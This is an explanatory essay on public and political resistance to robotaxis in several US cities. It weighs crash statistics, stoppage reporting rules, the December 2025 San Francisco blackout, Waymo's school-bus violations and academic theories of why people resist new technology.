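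As a safety measure, the monitor would probably help more with stoppages than with split-second emergencies. Someone in the driver's seat could move a stalled car, follow a firefighter's hand signals or drive a frightened passenger away from an attack. That would deal with most of San Francisco's complaints about stoppages. In a split-second emergency, though, the monitor may not react in time, because people struggle to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, for example, had a backup driver at the wheel.

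Like San Francisco's rule that a person must accompany each delivery robot, the monitor rule would remove most of the savings from automation. If stalls had been the only concern, the council could have required companies to clear a stalled car within a few minutes and let them choose how. Requiring a paid driver in every car makes more sense if the council also wants to preserve driving jobs, which supporters said was one of their aims.

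The council passed the ordinance on October 1. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and said on television the next day that it "doesn't make sense", according to Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. Frey said the rules amounted to a back-door ban on companies like Waymo and called for "thoughtful regulation for safety" instead. On October 15, supporters got seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto, as MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports. Five members voted against the override, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley promised to try again. That same week, the council in neighboring St. Paul moved more slowly, telling its planning commission to study rules on safety, data sharing and worker protections.

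Waymo had started testing in the Twin Cities with fewer than 10 cars, each with an employee at the wheel. Almost nobody in Minneapolis could have been stuck behind a driverless car, so the ordinance was a reaction to reports from elsewhere and the prospect of lost jobs rather than to how the cars behaved in the city. That doesn't make it unreasonable, because a city needn't wait until one of its own ambulances is blocked. But a developer who already knows about San Francisco's stalled cars learns very little about their driving from a vote in Minneapolis.

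### Massachusetts and New York

Boston councilors had proposed a similar rule in 2025, requiring a human safety operator in driverless cars. According to Rogelberg, no US city had passed such a rule by mid-September 2026. In nearby Cambridge, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo that October, and several groups warned the Transportation Committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). The Cambridge dispute had reached the testimony stage and was still far from an ordinance that a mayor could veto.

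In New York, opponents won at the state level. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have expanded automated vehicles beyond New York City, and Rogelberg reports that union leaders kept pushing to contain the robotaxi fleets. State control doesn't always favor the companies. An upstate city that wants a driverless taxi service can't approve one itself, just as San Diego can't refuse one.

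### The death of KitKat

In October 2025, a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner store in San Francisco's Mission District and was well known in the neighborhood. Jackie Fielder, who represents the area on the city's Board of Supervisors, then called on the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, backed a rally Fielder held. GrowSF, a local advocacy group that favors the cars, accused Fielder of exploiting a tragedy.

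The cat's death is almost no evidence of how often Waymos kill animals. American drivers travel roughly 3 trillion miles a year. Suppose, for illustration, that they kill a million cats a year, or one every 3 million miles. GrowSF puts Waymo's total at 56.7 million miles by May 2025, so at the same rate its cars would have killed about 19 cats by then. Nobody keeps a reliable count for either Waymos or human drivers. One famous death is consistent with Waymo killing far fewer cats per mile than human drivers do, or with it killing more and most of the deaths going unnoticed.

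A single death can still expose a fault, even if engineers don't know how common such accidents are. They can test whether the car could detect an animal underneath it before moving, and whether it would respond to a person shouting at it to stop. These tests matter for people as well as cats, since in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman who was trapped beneath it.

A human driver who kills a cat can stop, get out and apologize to the owner. When a robotaxi kills one, neighbors may be angry partly because nobody was there to do that. Better sensors wouldn't address this complaint, and a county vote would do so only if residents chose to ban the cars.

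### Who organizes on each side

Drivers' groups have opposed robotaxis in nearly all of these disputes, often on safety and economic grounds. Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, said Waymo's cars "are not fair competition" and also raised "serious safety concerns". Before the San Diego vote, council members Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert planned to appear with transportation workers, labor leaders and community advocates, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026).

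Waymo has organized at least as well. It counted 111 organizations behind the 29 letters supporting its 2026 expansion, including chambers of commerce, the National Federation of the Blind of California, groups for older people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Many of the letters described Waymo's engagement with the community, which suggests that the company had courted some of the signers. Their reasons may still be sincere. Blind people can't drive, so they have a more direct interest in robotaxis than almost anyone else who wrote in.

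People who want safer streets and fewer private cars are split over robotaxis. The California Bicycle Coalition and the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition wrote in support of Waymo. SanDiego350, Hatlestad's climate campaign group, opposes robotaxis as a distraction from better transit and safer street design. Like San Francisco's cone protesters, it objects to dependence on cars in general.

Of the 31 groups and individuals who first wrote to the commission about the 2026 expansion, 29 (94%) supported it. In the Chicago alderman's survey about delivery robots, 84% of respondents strongly opposed expansion. The machines are different, but both figures include only people who chose to respond.

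### Does a council vote reflect residents or organized workers?

There is good evidence that organized drivers influenced the Minneapolis vote. The ordinance would have directly protected their jobs, and they had been active at City Hall before Waymo arrived. In 2023, Wonsley and the Minnesota Uber & Lyft Drivers Association backed an ordinance to raise drivers' pay. The council passed it 7 to 5, but Frey vetoed it, according to Twin Cities Business' *Behind Minneapolis Mayor Frey’s Veto on Rideshare Ordinance*. The robotaxi dispute three years later involved the same mayor, one of the same leading council members and much the same division over ride-hailing work.

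But as Osman pointed out, drivers are residents too, and the council may have voted as it did because other residents sympathized with them. Frey can also claim to represent the public because he won a citywide election, while each council member answers to one ward. A poll of randomly chosen residents would be a better guide to public opinion than either, if it asked about the monitor rule itself and explained how it might affect fares and jobs.

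San Diego's unanimous vote was much easier to cast than the one that split 7 to 5, so it may not be stronger evidence of public opposition. Council members risk almost nothing by asking the state for more power. A member could support the resolution out of concern for drivers, because city councils like having more authority, or because of the news reports about blocked emergency crews that Trevellyan (2026) mentions in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*.

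San Francisco officials have been more critical of robotaxis than residents seem to be. GrowSF reported in October 2025 that two-thirds of San Franciscans supported autonomous vehicles, up from less than half in 2023. The group campaigns for the cars, so its figure deserves some caution. Many residents who support the cars may still want the city to regulate them.

### Are people owed a say even if the cars are safe?

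Even if robotaxis never hit anyone and never stalled, some residents would object that nobody had asked them. They would argue that a street is a shared place and that the people who live there can't avoid the cars, so they should decide whether to allow them. On this view, a good outcome doesn't make up for failing to get residents' permission.

But a tenant decides for one apartment, while thousands of people use the same street. If each of them had a veto, one person could block any change. Consent to robotaxis therefore has to be a collective decision, and it isn't obvious which group should make it. Californians also elect their state legislature, which passed the law that lets the DMV issue permits. Supporters of local control can answer that most of the state's voters will never be on a San Diego trolley stuck behind a Waymo.

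Opponents of a local veto point to the people it would harm. A majority who can drive would lose little by refusing robotaxis, but a blind neighbor might lose the chance to travel alone. A ban would also affect people outside the city, such as someone in Chula Vista who wants a ride to San Diego. If the cars crash less often than human drivers, a ban would result in avoidable injuries, including to visitors who had no vote.

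A vote on robotaxis alone would also be inconsistent. Nobody asks residents to approve each new Uber driver or delivery van, so such a vote would protect the services already on the road. San Diego's taxi committee could reply that taxis there already answer to a local regulator, and that Waymo is the one asking for special treatment.

These objections are strong against a veto but much weaker against more limited local control. MTS wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came at all, which is close to asking for a veto. But the state could have addressed its concern about the trolleys by requiring Waymo to agree with MTS on a plan for keeping its cars off the tracks and removing any that got stuck. Blind passengers in San Diego could still have had their rides.

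## What do official safety metrics leave out?

The best reason to let robotaxis into a city that doesn't want them is that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The evidence for this is good, and since July 2026 some of it has come from researchers outside the company. That same month, the federal road safety regulator told developers that driverless cars were getting in the way of ambulances and firefighters, a problem that crash rates don't measure.

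### What the crash data show

The outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that raw crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers aren't comparable. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 in damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report to the federal government even when a car only scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

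To correct for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) reviewed the companies' federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no crash had really occurred, which left 736 crashes. They then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They assumed so if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain but left the scene.

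Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed this test, and 89 of those involved Waymo cars. In 64 of the 89, the car was driving without human supervision. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't disclose how many miles their cars drive.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had about 4 per million, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven too little there for that to mean much.

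With only 64 crashes, chance alone could have moved the 68% figure to anywhere between roughly 59% and 75%. Many people also don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, so the recorded human crash rate is probably too low and Waymo's real advantage larger. But Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside to get hurt, so some of the reduction in injury crashes may come from empty cars rather than better driving.

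Neighbors in Chandler once complained that Waymo's vans stopped without warning and that drivers ran into them from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. This is strong evidence that sudden stops no longer cause an unusual number of crashes, but crash rates don't measure how often the driver behind has to brake hard to avoid one.

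Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more miles. Through June 2026, Waymo counts over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. It estimates 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 instead of over 1,000. The reduction was 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% for those that injured cyclists, neither of whom chose to ride in the cars. Waymo's 82% is reassuringly close to the institute's 81%, but both calculations depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

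Bystanders who care most about crashes have good reason to want Waymo's cars to replace human drivers. But a fleet that blocks a fire engine every day can have the same crash rate as one that never stalls. The rate also leaves out near misses, noise from cars outside a bedroom window and the time people lose behind a stopped car. If a patient dies because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, the death happens somewhere else, and no crash report would connect it to the car.

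### Eleven seconds at a curb

Near misses and confusion rarely leave a record, so researchers have looked for them on video. For "The Halting Problem" (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while testing self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of these filmed encounters.

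A family of four is standing at the curb of a residential street in the United States, wanting to cross where there is no crosswalk. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. A human driver would probably have nodded and gone, but this car stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds.

By now the family reasonably assumes the car is waiting for them, so they start to cross. The car starts moving at the same moment, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. A passenger in the back opens the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is driving itself.

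Nobody was hurt, so a crash database would not distinguish this trip from one on which the car met nobody. The car stopped for pedestrians, which appeared safe, but it did so after they had told it to go, and it drove on after seeming to signal them to cross.

The footage can show how such encounters go wrong, but the researchers can't say how often they do. People who upload videos of self-driving cars choose what to post, and they may prefer strange or impressive moments. The footage is also at least three years old.

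More recent fieldwork has found the same problem at four-way stops, where drivers go roughly in order of arrival and creep forward or hang back to settle who goes first when the order is unclear. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown explains that a self-driving car may stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. By the time it moves, another driver has sometimes given up waiting and moved too, so the car stops again. Hannah Pelikan, who studies how people interpret robots and has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". She advises that a machine should go promptly when people make room for it.

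Waymo's cars may now hesitate less. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal described one at a multilane four-way stop in San Francisco that pulled out alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. That would annoy different people than hesitation does, but it also wouldn't change the crash rate unless it caused a collision.

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, uses the term "accommodation work" for what people do to make room for machines. It reports that researchers have repeatedly observed this work around robots in public, and the pedestrians who stepped aside for delivery robots in Seoul were doing it too. Accommodation work makes crash rates harder to interpret, because they don't show whether the car avoided a collision or the family jumped out of the way.

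### How a stalled car became a number

Longer stops are easier to count, but California didn't require anyone to count most of them until 2025. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), companies that charged fares did have to report how many pickups and drop-offs happened more than 18 inches from the curb, but that measure left out cars that stalled in the middle of a trip.

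Even the 18-inch measure worked badly. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported zero such stops and Waymo redacted its figure, according to *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023) by SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which plans and funds transportation in the city. The two agencies believed that both companies' cars usually stopped in a travel lane to let people in and out. If they were even partly right, Cruise's zero resulted more from how such stops were defined than from where its cars stopped.

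City agencies had been complaining about stalled cars for months by then. In January 2023 they sent the commission protest letters, which the companies called a standard part of the regulatory process. Around the same time, a bystander filmed six Cruise cars stopped at an intersection, reportedly for 20 minutes. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) includes the post with the video.

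On May 25, 2023, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma opened a process to collect better data. In her ruling, she mentioned cars that blocked traffic, interfered with transit or impeded first responders, the same problems the city had been reporting. Commission staff proposed that companies report every time a car entered a minimal risk condition, a fallback state in which the car usually stops.

The argument that followed was mostly about which stops should count:

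- Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only cars that someone had to go out and retrieve. They said that many other stops were not a sign of any problem.
- The city wanted every unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that required help, whether remote or in person.
- Steven Shladover, who spoke at the commission's workshop, wanted to go further and count every occasion on which a car asked a human for help.

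In November 2024 the commission adopted a definition much closer to the city's. A "stoppage event", a name Waymo suggested, occurs when a car stops, can't proceed without outside assistance and stays put for a set time. For stops of 30 seconds or more, companies report fleet-wide totals and average durations. They also report each stop of two minutes or more separately, including whether the car blocked a bus, a fire station, a bike lane or a curb ramp.

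San Francisco's traffic-cone protesters can't have prompted this rule, because their campaign began about six weeks after Shiroma's ruling. The commission also received no public comments in the proceeding. Publicity from the protests and Cruise's crash that October may have made it harder for the commission to drop the idea during the 17 months before it voted, but that is a guess. The city's contribution is much better documented. The city described the problem before the commission acted and proposed the 30-second threshold that the commission used for fleet totals.

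The city learned about many of the stops from firefighters, bus operators and people who called to complain. Those complaints helped produce a metric because an agency collected them and turned them into a proposal specific enough to adopt. This took almost two years from the first protest letters, and the companies didn't have to apply the full definition until April 2025.

The rule would still exclude the 11-second stop at the curb, which was too short to count and ended without anyone's help. A taxi drivers' group had asked the commission to collect data on erratic driving as well, but the definition covers only stopped cars. The companies report quarterly, so the commission may not learn about problems on a given night until months later.

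### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, according to Future Transport-News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage*. They work well when a few lights are out, and the company says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when hundreds of cars need confirmation at once, a queue forms, and the waiting cars together block the streets even though each one is being careful. Suppose remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute but receive 60.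 After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another six minutes.

Crash rates from normal days would not have revealed this failure, however much data they included, because it happens only when many cars need help at the same time.

In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) stated that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first hours of the outage, and that requests began to surge at around 5 p.m. But according to SFMTA records, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that more units could get in.

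Things got worse after 5 p.m. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43, a dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders because a car was blocking Grant Avenue near an active fire, and was still on hold ten minutes later. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55, but the city received most of the reports between 6 and 8 p.m., when stranded cars were still in the streets. Over the afternoon and evening, dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the hotline. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

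Firefighters were therefore the first people known to have noticed a problem, more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes. Waymo was in the best position to notice earlier, since its cars were sending it requests all afternoon, but it had no alarm for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It has since added one. Waymo also already had some warning that its hotline could fail. During another emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

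Bystanders made the failure public through social media videos of Waymos stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes. Most of the city's incident reports also came from the public, with 32 of the 42 including calls to 311.

On January 9, commission officials asked Waymo how many of its cars had stalled. The company's representative mentioned a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders but declined to give a total, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo voluntarily released the figures three weeks later.

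It reported 1,593 stoppage events of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area during those hours, so many of them must have stopped more than once. In its summary of a later city hearing, the SFCTA, a public agency, mistook the number of events for the number of cars and wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled. Waymo had warned during the debate over the stoppage rule that the public might misinterpret this kind of data.

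The total also includes stops that did little or no harm, such as a car waiting in a jam that other people had caused. More than 96% ended with the car driving off by itself. Staff, contractors or first responders had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases. Under the definition that Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted in 2023, only those 63 would have been counted.

But a stop that ends without a retrieval can still last a long time. Even if all 1,593 stops had lasted exactly two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a combined 53 hours. The real total must be higher, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Its figures also omit locations, so San Francisco officials can't tell how many stops were in front of a bus or a fire engine.

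The city identified 42 incidents, while Waymo logged 1,593 stops, or about 38 for every incident. The comparison is rough, because a quarter of the incidents involved several cars and many of the stops bothered nobody. Still, the city heard about only a small fraction of the stalled cars, even on a day when people were unusually likely to notice them. City staff also say they were too busy to record everything they saw. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the streets are clear.

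Dispatch records show that a Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, which nobody could have learned from the number 1,593. The city doesn't say whether the delay harmed the patient, which is what we most want to know.

The blackout also renewed an argument about what counts as a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that the jams show why he has spent four years asking for a "floor" under the minimal risk condition in the main engineering standard for automated driving. With that floor, a company couldn't call a car safely stopped just because it had stopped in an active lane.

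### July 4, 2026, and the federal letter

Just over six months after the blackout, Waymos blocked San Francisco's streets again on the Fourth of July, when everyone expected crowds. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens stalled in the traffic after the fireworks, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of battery. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours. People got out of their cars to yell at the empty vehicles. Elsewhere, at least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks in the road, and one of the cars caught fire.

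The public account of that night came from people in the traffic jam and passengers who filmed their rides. Waymo presumably noticed the low batteries before anyone on the street did, because it charges its own cars and has to track them. Bystanders could see only that the cars had stopped, so their anger was good evidence that the road was blocked but didn't show why. Human drivers were stuck in the same holiday traffic, so it is also hard to say how much of the two-hour delay was Waymo's fault.

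Figures on the stoppages should exist, because the 2024 rule required Waymo to send the commission its July through September data by November 1. But the public may not see them, because Waymo did not give up its confidentiality claims over its quarterly reports when it released the blackout numbers.

On July 8, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Administrator Jonathan Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He asked developers to focus their resources on fixing the problem and planned to meet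 with them by the end of the month.

The letter is significant because NHTSA, which sent it, supports driverless cars and so has little motive to exaggerate the industry's failures. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists its efforts to help the industry, such as proposing updates to vehicle safety standards and streamlining exemptions from them. However, the letter gives no counts and doesn't name a company, so we can't tell from it whether the problem was getting worse per mile or only growing along with the fleets.

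NHTSA was also late. San Francisco's firefighters had been writing up such incidents since 2022, as the fire chief told the state commission in 2023. NHTSA may have been late partly because the federal reporting system for these cars covers crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it doesn't have to be reported. Meanwhile, others kept recording these cases. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on better fallbacks than stopping, cites a March news report about a Waymo that blocked paramedics on their way to a mass shooting in Austin.

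### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo's school-bus violations are a useful test because neither protesters nor crash statistics drew attention to them. Drivers have to stop and wait when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymos slowed or stopped, then drove on while the arm was still out.

Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses between May and November 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). In September, a local television station aired video of one Waymo driving around a stopped bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as what prompted the inquiry.

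Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* starts with a car that drove past a school bus's extended stop arm on September 22. Waymo says it found this case through "field monitoring", so it was watching for such events, but this was months after the first case that Atlanta's schools reported.

The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing a stop arm, but the violations by Waymos still went unnoticed. Bus drivers hadn't reported any, and the district searched its footage for them only after hearing about the Atlanta case, its assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district then found violations going back to the first week of classes in August.

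The district counted 19 violations by November 20, an average of 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, complains that five of them came after the company gave assurances that new software was in place. In one, a Waymo drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during its buses' busiest hours.

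Waymo refused. It said another update on November 17 had made its cars better than human drivers at driving around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued, and the recall couldn't have fixed the cause of one of them. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus picking up students. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and several human drivers went past. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the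 stop arms were still out.

The software had done better than the people around it until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Whether the software or the worker made the mistake hardly matters to the children getting on the bus, because both are part of the system that Waymo put on the road. But the fix depends on it, since better bus detection wouldn't have helped if the car was going to defer to a mistaken human. Another Waymo passed a bus that was loading children on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

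The January incident involved no crash, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported no injuries in the Atlanta cases. These violations didn't raise Waymo's crash rate, but most parents would want to know about them before a child is hurt.

Austin's school district reported thousands of illegal passes of stopped buses that school year, and officials said the vast majority involved human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so these totals don't show that Waymos are safer around buses. Checking Waymo's claim to be better than people would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo could get its count from its logs, and the district could estimate the count for human drivers by sampling its bus footage and counting those who stopped.

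## Is resistance a warning, a fear of the new or a defense of interests?

People may resist a machine because it harms them, because they aren't used to it or because it threatens their income. Social scientists and historians developed all three explanations while studying older technologies, and each suggests a different response from a company. If the resistance is a warning of harm, the company should look for the fault. If people are only unfamiliar with its machines, it can wait. If they are protecting their livelihoods, they could keep opposing the machines even after the company fixes every fault.

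The explanations also make different predictions, which polls can partly test:

| Explanation | Who should object most | What should reduce opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of harm | People who run into the problem | Fixing the problem |
| Unfamiliarity | People with the least experience of the machines | Time and ordinary encounters |
| Defense of interests | People who stand to lose income or status | Compensation or protection |

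One person's resistance can be all three at once. A taxi driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi for the first time may be right that it is blocking the road, nervous about the machine and worried about paying next month's rent.

### Resistance as acute pain

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, thinks resistance affects technical projects much as pain affects a person. A walker with a sharp pain in one foot stops looking at the view, wonders whether to go on and checks the shoe for a stone. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology*, argues that resistance similarly signals trouble, draws attention to it, prompts people to evaluate what they are doing and leads them to change it. California's rule on reporting stalled robotaxis came about in roughly this way, partly through complaints from firefighters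 and bus operators.

The evidence for Bauer's view came from *Resistance to change* (1991), a case study of office automation based on interviews and documents. Users' resistance drew the project leaders' attention to faults in the hardware, the software and the organization. Over three years, the users moved from general skepticism to "critical acceptance", and user-friendliness became more important in decisions about the system.

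*Resistance to Change* (Bauer, 1992), a doctoral thesis, reconstructs how the Swiss banking group Raiffeisen introduced computer services in its central bank and 24 branches between 1983 and 1991. It draws on two opinion surveys with just over 300 responses each, 134 documents and 34 interviews. The thesis is especially useful on how organizations avoid learning from resistance. Staff may all know about a problem that nobody writes down, which Bauer calls organizational denial. They may write it down but treat it as peculiar to one place and time, so that nothing about the project has to change. Or they may settle on a single cause with an easy fix. In July 2026, the federal road safety regulator objected to something much like the second of these habits when it told robotaxi developers that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

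Over the three years of the 1991 study, the system improved and the users got used to it. Either change could have turned skeptics into critical supporters, so the study doesn't establish that fixing faults won them over.

Offices also differ from streets because a bank needs its clerks to use the new computers and has to deal with those who won't, while a robotaxi company doesn't need anything from the passengers on a blocked bus. This matters for the analogy with the body, because an injured foot belongs to the same person as the brain that decides whether to keep walking, but on a street one party gets hurt and another decides, so the signal may never reach the party deciding.

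Like pain, public resistance can also mislead. Some of San Francisco's cone protesters would have opposed robotaxis however well they drove. People can also direct their anger at the wrong company. The man who waved a revolver at a Waymo van in Chandler mentioned a death that involved an Uber. And a serious problem may provoke no resistance because people don't know about it. Waymos were illegally passing school buses in Austin for weeks before the school district noticed.

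Bauer knew that the analogy between resistance and pain was contentious, and the thesis thanks a discussion group of fellow students who did not believe it was a good one. In *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, Bauer (1995) calls the argument speculative and grants that resistance can be dysfunctional, but treats dysfunction as secondary. Two cases in which resistance was useful can't show how often it is useful.

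Bauer also focuses more on the effects of resistance than on its causes, so the pain analogy is compatible with the other two explanations. Taxi drivers who only want to protect their fares can still draw a regulator's attention to blocked bus lanes, which may get the lanes cleared. The stronger claim that resistance reveals misalignment requires that the cars' behavior caused at least some of the resistance.

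Bauer's comparison of computers with nuclear power helps explain why robotaxis provoke organized opposition. People could decide for themselves how much to use a computer, and resistance to computers stayed local. Nuclear power was mostly a yes-or-no choice, and it produced mass movements. Nobody has to order a robotaxi, but other people on the street can't decide individually whether to share it with them, so their situation is closer to the one with nuclear power.

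### Getting used to the machines

Pollsters often assume that opposition will fade. Michelle Neiss of DHM Research, which surveyed 666 Americans in April 2026, writes that attitudes "will undoubtedly shift as driverless cars move from novelty to neighborhood fixture".

Experience with robotaxis can reassure people, but only if most of it is good. Someone who knows them only from viral videos has seen them at their worst, and a few hundred uneventful encounters would correct that impression. But a firefighter who has had to work around five stalled robotaxis is more familiar with them than almost anyone, and may well like them less each time.

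Researchers have repeatedly found that people who are more familiar with automated vehicles are also more accepting of them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, concludes that this tends to be true of people who have experience with the vehicles. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalyzed a 2021 survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing the cars. On average, car owners who called themselves extremely familiar with the technology rated its safety at 4.0 out of 5, while those who were not familiar at all rated it at 2.8. This result is more relevant than most because the respondents were bystanders. But people who like a technology also read more about it, so the gap doesn't show that learning about the cars changed anyone's mind.

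### Losing a living

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, observes that new technology almost always makes somebody worse off. A hand weaver's skill loses most of its value when a power loom can do the same work, and the weaver can't easily take that skill to another trade. Customers will buy the cheaper cloth, so the weaver can't compete in the market and can resist only through politics, guild rules or smashing the loom. Bauer sums up the economist's view of resistance as the vested interests of old capital in ideas, skills and machinery.

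If the defense of interests explains opposition to robotaxis, that opposition should be strongest among people who drive for a living. It should also grow as the cars improve, because a robotaxi that never stalls is a greater threat to drivers' jobs.

The term "vested interests" makes such opposition sound illegitimate, but Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, viewed it more sympathetically. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), a history of disputes over technologies from coffee to genetically modified crops, he argued that people fear loss more than novelty. They may lose their income, identity or way of life, and they resist hardest when they expect a few people to get the benefits while everyone shares the risks.

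Recorded music is one of Juma's cases. Sound films and records put many American theater musicians out of work, and in 1942 their union stopped its members from making records. The musicians were right that recordings would cost them jobs, though they didn't stop the technology. The largest record companies held out for about two years, then agreed to pay royalties into a union fund that hired musicians to play free public concerts.

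### San Francisco changes its mind

San Francisco is the best place to test these explanations because its residents have lived with large numbers of robotaxis the longest and pollsters have asked them about the cars more than once. GrowSF, the local group that campaigns for the cars, sponsored two polls with the same question. In September 2023, 44% of voters supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" with passengers, and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

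The sponsor has a stake in the answer, but the question is neutral and the method is respectable. The research firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters for the second poll, by phone and online, in English and Chinese. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so a 23-point rise can't be due to chance.

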